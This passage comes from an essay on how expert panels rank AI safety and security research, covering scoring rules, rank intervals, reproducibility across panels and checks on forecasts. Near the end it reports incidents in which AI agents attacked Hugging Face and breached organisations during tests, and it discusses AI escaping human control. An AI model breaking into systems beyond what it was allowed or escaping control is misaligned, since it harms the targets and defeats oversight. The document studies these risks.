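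With the original ratings in the numerator, the hub would come first whether that member chose 4 or 5, and auditing protocols would fall from second to fourth. A funder can therefore have some confidence that the hub takes little effort for what it offers, though most members thought it offered only a moderate amount. The agenda would be easier to use if it printed the three components of each score side by side. A government that can take on hard projects could then ignore the effort column, and a foundation that knows of private work could correct the counts.

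### Medians and rank-based rules

An organiser can avoid choosing numbers for the levels by ranking on the median rating. Chen and colleagues recommend the median for rating scales because changing the numbers assigned to the levels cannot reverse a ranking of medians, as long as the levels stay in order. But medians on a five-point scale produce many ties. For example, all ten of the agenda's most important projects have a median of 4.

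Ranking by the share of members who gave at least a certain rating breaks most of the ties, but the organiser has to choose that minimum rating. The deterrence strategy comes first of the ten by the share of 5s, but ties for last with auditing protocols by the share of 4s and 5s. A funder looking for projects that a few experts consider vital would count only 5s, while one who needs broad support would count 4s and 5s.

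Another approach is to turn each member's ratings into an order of preference before combining them. In a Borda count with three candidates, a member's first choice gets two points, the second gets one point, and the third gets none. As with best-worst scaling, generous raters gain no extra influence. But the method discards how strongly members feel, and it is awkward when they skip candidates or give equal ratings. With 68 projects and five rating levels, every member must have given many projects the same rating.

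Borda results can also change when the organiser adds a candidate to the list. Suppose three members prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. With only these two candidates, A wins. The organiser then adds C, which nobody puts first:

| Members | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |

A now has 6 points and B has 7, although no member has changed their mind about A and B. This is a serious weakness for setting AI priorities, because researchers decide how finely to divide each topic. Average ratings don't have this problem unless the new candidate leads members to rate the others differently.

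Organisers can also ask members to pick only their top choice from each of several small sets of items. *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022) describes how to estimate scores from these choices and put intervals around the resulting ranks. Members find this easier than ranking 68 items, but each answer carries less information, so organisers need more answers.

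### Weighting members by their accuracy

All of these rules give every member the same influence. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which he developed in the 1980s, gives more influence to members who do well on test questions. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, a 2019 study, used this model. Experts gave a lowest plausible, a highest plausible and a best estimate of the price change for each type of food. They also answered related test questions whose answers only the analysts knew.

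Each expert gets two scores from the test questions, one for calibration and one for informativeness. Calibration measures whether the true values fall inside the expert's ranges as often as they should. If an expert gives 80% ranges for ten quantities, about eight of them should contain the true value. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, and it is included because anyone can capture every true value by giving very wide ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration is below a cutoff.

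In an invented example, three people estimate how many staff-years a security standard would take, and answer 10, 12 and 40. The plain average is about 21. If they are weighted 0.6, 0.4 and 0 based on their answers to test questions, the average falls to 10.8. The weighting is an improvement if the third person is careless, but a serious mistake if they are the only one who has run such a project and were unlucky on the test.

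With only ten questions, an expert can easily score well or badly by chance. An expert whose 80% ranges contain the true answer 80% of the time has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right, and one whose ranges contain it only 60% of the time has a 17% chance of getting eight or more right. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

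In the best-known evidence for Cooke's method, it scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the researchers measured success with the same formula and questions that they used to set the weights. A fair test would set the weights with some questions and measure accuracy on others. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested the method with language models in place of experts, and found that equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong and that Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when some were unreliable. An organiser who has chosen panel members carefully may therefore gain little from using Cooke's weights.

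Weighting experts by performance also requires questions with known answers. No test can show who is best at judging whether deterrence matters more than confidential computing, since that depends partly on values. Effort estimates are better suited to testing, because an organiser could ask experts how long past security projects took and how many people worked on them, then give more weight to the estimates of those who answered more accurately. In the agenda, effort probably affects cost-effectiveness more than importance does, and only seven people estimated it, so testing their accuracy would be useful even if the organiser kept the weights equal.

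### Intervals for ranks

Researchers often put an interval around a score but print its rank as if it were certain. Statisticians have worked out how to give ranks intervals too, and the usual method has three steps:

1. For every pair of candidates, calculate an interval for the difference between their scores. The intervals must be wide enough for all of them to be right at once, usually with 95% confidence.
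2. Count how many candidates are clearly above the one in question, meaning that the whole interval for the difference is on one side of zero. Add one to get its best possible rank.
3. Count how many are clearly below it, and subtract that from the total number to get its worst possible rank.

If two of 20 candidates are clearly above a project and five are clearly below it, its rank is between 3 and 15. This range can be wide even with far more data than an expert panel has. *csranks* (2024), which describes software for these calculations, uses the 2018 PISA tests of 15-year-olds as an example. The United Kingdom came 13th among OECD countries in mathematics, but its true rank could have been from 7 to 23.

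The 20 projects with published scores in the agenda form 190 pairs. With so many comparisons, a difference has to be about 3.6 standard errors to count as clear. The largest difference on the remapped scale, between intelligence sharing and the hub, is about 2.4 standard errors if the ratings are independent. By this method, the deterrence strategy could rank anywhere from 1 to 20. Gekker and colleagues have the individual answers, so they could probably narrow the range by comparing each member's ratings of the same two projects.

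On the original scale, confidential computing's average rating is 1.61 points higher than the hub's, a gap of nearly five standard errors. The remapping makes such differences harder to detect because each project's score then depends heavily on a few ratings of 5.

These figures are approximate, because the usual formulas work best with large samples and each project had between nine and 14 ratings. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) offers a method for small samples, but it applies to vote counts where each person chooses one option. An organiser could use it if every member also named a single top project.

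### When to publish tiers

If most of the intervals overlap, a numbered list is more precise than the panel's ratings justify. The organiser can instead publish tiers, with the candidates in each tier listed alphabetically. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) similarly gives tied candidates the same set of ranks. If three hospitals tie for second place, each is given ranks 2 to 4, because a tiny change in performance could put them in any order. The same calculations can produce a set of candidates that very probably includes the best one. *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023) extends the idea to a set that should include all of the true top three, which would suit a funder drawing up a shortlist.

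A numbered order is reasonable when the intervals for ranks are narrow enough for the decision being made. A funder who can support ten projects needs to know whether the tenth is really better than the 11th, but not which is third and which is fourth. In the agenda, provable limits ranks tenth (35.20) and the risk-management framework 11th (33.14), but the framework would rise to sixth if one member changed a 4 to a 5. A top ten is therefore also sensitive to small changes in ratings, though only at the cutoff. It is better to put the cutoff at a wide gap in the scores, or to label the candidates on either side as borderline.

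Organisers should also use tiers when reasonable scoring rules disagree. Of the ten most important projects, only the deterrence strategy, intelligence sharing and confidential computing are not dominated by any other. The deterrence strategy comes first when a step multiplies importance by ten, intelligence sharing when it multiplies by nine, and confidential computing when the steps are equal. An unordered top tier of these three would have been easier to defend than a first place won by 0.14 points. Chance could still have kept another project out of that tier, because only nine to 12 people rated each of the three.

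Tiers still give a funder more guidance than an unranked list such as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Within a tier, the funder can choose between projects using criteria the panel didn't rate, such as whether a capable team is ready to start.

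## Checking whether a ranking can be trusted

Intervals and tiers show how far chance could have changed a ranking, but they come from the same answers as the ranking. To decide whether to trust it, a reader needs outside evidence: what a second panel concluded, which of the first panel's forecasts came true, and what has happened since the first panel answered.

### Would another panel agree?

In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) ran three panels at the same time for each of two procedures, hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation (which restores blood flow to the heart). Each panel had nine members, drawn at random, within groups, from specialist societies' nominations. The panels separately rated the same patient descriptions from 1 to 9, using the RAND–UCLA method for judging whether a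 treatment is appropriate.

| Question | Agreement between panels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the heart procedure inappropriate for this patient? | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| Is the heart procedure necessary for this patient? | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |
| Is a hysterectomy inappropriate for this patient? | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

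kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The heart panels agreed on about 95% of the descriptions when judging whether the procedure was inappropriate, but their kappa was only 0.52. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement, because the panels seldom called the procedure inappropriate.

Suppose two panels each choose ten of 100 projects for a funder's shortlist, and six projects appear on both lists. The panels agree on 92 projects, the six they both chose and the 86 they both left out. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. An organiser could truthfully report 92% agreement, although four of the ten projects on each shortlist are missing from the other.

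Shekelle and colleagues also applied each panel's standards to real patients. The share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, meaning it was about twice as high under one panel's standards as under another's. The share classed as necessary varied by only 20%. They concluded that the method may help to compare groups of patients, but that doctors shouldn't use it alone to decide one patient's treatment. A funder could likewise use a ranking to help decide which kinds of project deserve more money, but not as the sole reason to reject an application.

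Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012), in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*, reviewed 37 studies of the method in surgery. Agreement between panels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.52 to 0.83. Repeat ratings of the same procedure gave kappas of 0.64 to 0.81, so some of the disagreement between panels may arise because people don't always answer the same way twice.

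None of the three recent studies of AI priorities ran parallel panels. An organiser can get part of the benefit by splitting one panel at random and ranking each half's answers separately. Saeri and colleagues' panel is large enough for this, with about 120 people rating dangerous capabilities. Gekker and colleagues' workshop had 14 members, so a split would leave seven in each half, with only four or five ratings for some projects. A split also shows only the effect of chance, because both halves saw the same list and answered the same questions, and testing the effect of those choices requires a second organiser.

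### Two rankings of AI research compared

The 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues and the 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues come closest to being the same exercise run by different organisers. Both panels rated confidential computing and secure storage for model weights as important but difficult ways to protect AI models. In the survey, confidential computing tied for 7th of 76 areas by importance but 46th by tractability, and weight protection tied for 11th by importance but 54th by tractability. In the agenda, confidential computing and tamper-proof hardware for weights ranked 4th and 9th of 68 for importance, but their cost-effectiveness scores were only 0.02 and 0.03.

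The two top lists otherwise look very different. The table matches the agenda's ten most important projects with the closest areas in the survey.

| Project in the agenda | Importance rank of 68 | Closest area in the survey | Importance rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter attacks | 1 | None | – |
| Government intelligence sharing | 2 | None | – |
| Rules for what AI agents may access and do | 3 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | Tied 30th |
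| Confidential computing | 4 | Confidential computing | Tied 7th |
| Using AI to write more secure code | 5 | None | – |
| Public-private partnerships | 6 | None | – |
| Channels for sharing information | 7 | None | – |
| Auditing protocols | 8 | Auditing mechanisms | Too few ratings |
| Tamper-proof hardware for weights | 9 | Weight protection | Tied 11th |
| Provable limits on what AI can do | 10 | Formal verification | 43rd |

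Much of the difference comes from what was on each list. O'Brien and colleagues left policy out of their survey, so their respondents couldn't rate four of the agenda's top seven projects. Tests of whether models help people make biological weapons came second in the survey but fall outside the agenda's definition of AI security. Tests of hacking ability do fit that definition, but Gekker and colleagues publish scores for only 20 of their 68 projects, so readers can't tell whether members rated such tests poorly or never saw them.

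Matching items between the lists also takes judgement. The agenda's rules for AI agents could equally correspond to the survey's tools for tracking what agents do, which tied for 5th in importance. On that reading, the two panels shared a concern about agents and disagreed less than they appear to in the table.

The questions differed too. The survey defined importance as reducing the risk of severe harm from AI, while the agenda defined it as advancing AI security. A good test for dangerous biological knowledge could greatly reduce the risk of severe harm without doing much to advance AI security. The survey also did not account for how many groups were already working on an area. O'Brien and colleagues name five organisations outside the AI companies that test for dangerous capabilities. If each counted as an existing effort, the agenda's formula would divide the score for such work by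 six.

The formulas treat difficulty very differently. The survey's average tractability ratings ranged only from 2.33 to 4.33, so being the hardest area rather than the easiest reduced a promise score by less than half. In the agenda, the figure for effort and existing work varied by a factor of hundreds. As a result, confidential computing ranked 23rd of 76 for promise in the survey but had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the agenda's 20 published projects.

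The effect of panel membership is harder to isolate. Machine learning researchers dominated the survey, while 11 of the 14 workshop members had expertise in both cybersecurity and AI, and four worked in government. In the survey, measuring cyber threats from advanced AI received an average importance of 4.25, but only four people rated it. For a similar item in the agenda, analyzing how AI hacking could affect society, the published scores imply an average of about 3.5 from 11 people. The gap may reflect a real difference of opinion, but with so few ratings it could also be due to chance, or to the different questions.

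The panels' agreement about protecting models is more persuasive because it held even though the list, the questions and most of the people changed. But the studies were not entirely independent. Sella Nevo, a senior author of the agenda, apparently also led work that O'Brien and colleagues cite as an example of research on protecting weights and data centres. They invited each such paper's first author, so Nevo was probably invited. They also thank Buck Shlegeris, another of the agenda's authors, for feedback. People in a small field read and advise one another, so two panels drawn from it can make the same mistake.

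A future organiser could make a new ranking easier to compare with an earlier study by including ten of that study's items, with their original wording and questions. If the new panel rates them much as the old one did, differences in the rest of the ranking probably come from the new list or formula. If it doesn't, either the panel's membership or the circumstances have changed since the earlier study.

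### Forecasts that have come due

A second panel can repeat the first panel's mistakes, so a reader should also check forecasts against what happened. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from experts and superforecasters in 2022. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred.

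| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 30,000 by the superforecasters' figures. But general progress in AI makes all four more likely, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones.

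The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, both groups did far better than educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. An organiser should therefore calculate a trend forecast wherever data exist, and ask panel members whose forecasts differ from it to explain why.

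The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel of AI experts made a similar mistake about programming. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median forecast of 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and a system later scored 33%. The benchmark gains new problems over time, though, so the forecast and the score may refer to different sets of problems. If the system was tested on an easier set, the comparison exaggerates the error. Members also disagreed widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting a score of at least 60% by 2030.

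In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Some forecasters had expected the hacking tasks to be hard and had not extended the existing trend. That error matters for an AI security panel because members who expect attackers' tools to improve slowly may rate defences as less urgent.

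Good short-term forecasters are not necessarily reliable about distant risks. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Resolved questions are more useful for checking the assumptions behind a ranking. For example, if a panel rated a safeguard as unimportant because it expected AI agents to remain unreliable until 2030, but the agents became reliable in 2026, the panel should reconsider the rating.

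Medicine has a way to test priorities as well as forecasts. Lawson and colleagues report that heart patients tended to do better when their treatment matched the panels' classification. A research funder could run a similar test by funding some lower-ranked projects and comparing their progress with that of the top-ranked ones. If it funds only the top-ranked projects, it can't learn whether the panel was right to reject the others. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents how to measure progress in each area, and a funder could start from those answers.

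### What a quiet decade shows

Severe risks rarely provide feedback on whether expert estimates were accurate. In 2005, the office of US Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation. On average, they gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack happened, but there was a 71% chance of that even if their estimate was exactly right, so the outcome doesn't show that they were alarmist.

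Suppose a reader in 2005 thought the true figure was equally likely to be 29% or 3%. After ten years without an attack, the probability that the higher figure was right would fall only from 50% to 42%:

0.71 / (0.71 + 0.97) ≈ 0.42

If the risk stayed the same, the chance of no attack over five such decades would be about 17%. People who took the warning seriously may also have helped prevent an attack. Lugar had helped create a programme that paid for securing and dismantling weapons in the former Soviet Union, and nobody can observe what would have happened in that decade without it.

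The specialists also considered a major chemical attack about as likely as a nuclear one. In August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Neither that attack nor the absence of a nuclear one shows whether their estimates were accurate.

Several forecasts together provide a stronger test than one. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those figures were right and the risks were independent, the chance that none of them would cause a catastrophe by then would be about 15% at most, so a period without one would be fairly strong evidence that the figures were too high. Because the risks overlap, the evidence would be weaker. The organiser also needs to say in advance who will decide whether a catastrophe has happened, particularly for financial losses that build up from many small frauds.

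A better approach is to ask experts about an earlier sign of danger. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected models to reach that level after 2030, but when the researchers and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test, one already had.

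Ten years without such an epidemic would do little to show which estimate is right, because the chance of that is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%. The test result, by contrast, was available within months. By the experts' own reasoning, it moved the risk towards the higher figure, although a model that answers questions well may still be of limited help in a laboratory. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders could bring the risk back down to 0.4%, and governments can act on both before an epidemic occurs.

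### How quickly answers go out of date

A report can appear months after the experts gave their opinions. Saeri and colleagues published their study in June 2026, but their experts gave their final answers in November 2025. The national security survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues closed on 15 July 2026 and was published on 2 September. In the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, Tkeshelashvili says that many respondents had already needed to update their predictions in recent months, and that the incidents in which companies lost control of advanced models all happened after the survey closed.

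Some of these incidents began before 15 July. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to 11–13 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that Anthropic's incidents went back to April. But the public learned about them only after 15 July, so few respondents could have taken them into account.

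Such incidents should change some answers much more than others.

| Answer | Reason to change it |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI agents will break into systems without permission | Strong, because it has now happened |
| Chance that AI will escape human control within ten years | Moderate, because the incidents show one way it could begin |
| Chance that AI will kill ten million people | Weak, because it would require far more than these incidents |
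| Importance of limiting what agents can access | Strong for members who had doubted that agents would do this |
| Number of existing efforts | Strong once companies and governments respond |
| Progress that $10 million would buy | Weak, unless the incidents showed which methods work |
| How much risk is acceptable in return for AI leadership | Weak, because this is mainly a value judgement |
| Severity of discrimination by AI | None |

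Ratings in the last row can serve as a check. If members also raise their estimates for discrimination after a hacking incident, they may simply feel more alarmed about AI in general.

How far a forecast should move depends on how surprising the event was. Suppose a member gave a 33% chance, or odds of about 1 to 2, that AI will escape human control. If the member thinks incidents like these were twice as likely in a world heading for loss of control as in one that wasn't, the odds double to 1 to 1, or 50%. If the member thinks they were equally likely in both, the forecast should stay at 33%. An organiser can learn more by asking members for this comparison than from the new forecast alone.

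O'Brien and colleagues reported that new problems had emerged since their survey closed in March 2025, including the safety of models that reason at length before answering. They suggested a survey that stays open and updates continuously. This would catch changes sooner, but people may answer just after something has frightened them. A safer design fixes the dates of repeat rounds in advance, perhaps once a year, and adds a short extra round after any event that meets a written definition. If the organiser repeats the questions only after bad news, the results will exaggerate any upward trend.

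The extra round can be brief, with only the questions whose answers the event should affect and one or two whose answers it shouldn't. Asking the same people makes small changes easier to detect. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the change is 0.20 when the organiser compares 50 people with 50 different people, but about 0.11 when the same 50 people answer twice and their two ratings have a correlation of 0.7. A group of new members should answer too, since the original members may stick to their earlier answers.

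A repeat round also has to account for the shorter time left before a fixed end date. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, over about five years. If the risk is the same each year, that belief implies a 13.5% chance over the three years left in late 2027. A repeat at that point that asked about 2030 and got 13.5% might look like good news, even though nobody had changed their mind. The organiser can avoid this by asking about the next five years each time and converting any forecasts with a fixed end date into annual risks.

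### What to look for in a published ranking

Even a sound ranking can have a misleading summary. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected a report from its expert panel after critics objected to a headline probability. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the experts had predicted what share of panel members would later choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress, not how likely rapid progress was. Their average answer was 23%. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objects that a later summary differed from the full report on when AI will beat the best human forecasters. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but readers can compare the two documents.

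Before relying on a ranking, a reader should look for:

- the exact question behind the headline figure
- the dates on which members answered, and any major events since
- the full list of candidates, including the low scorers and the subjects that the organiser left out
- the number of people who rated each candidate, and where they work
- how many of the top ten would survive with half the panel, or with another reasonable formula
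- what the organisers and members stand to gain
- some forecasts that will resolve within two years, with a named judge and a simple trend for comparison
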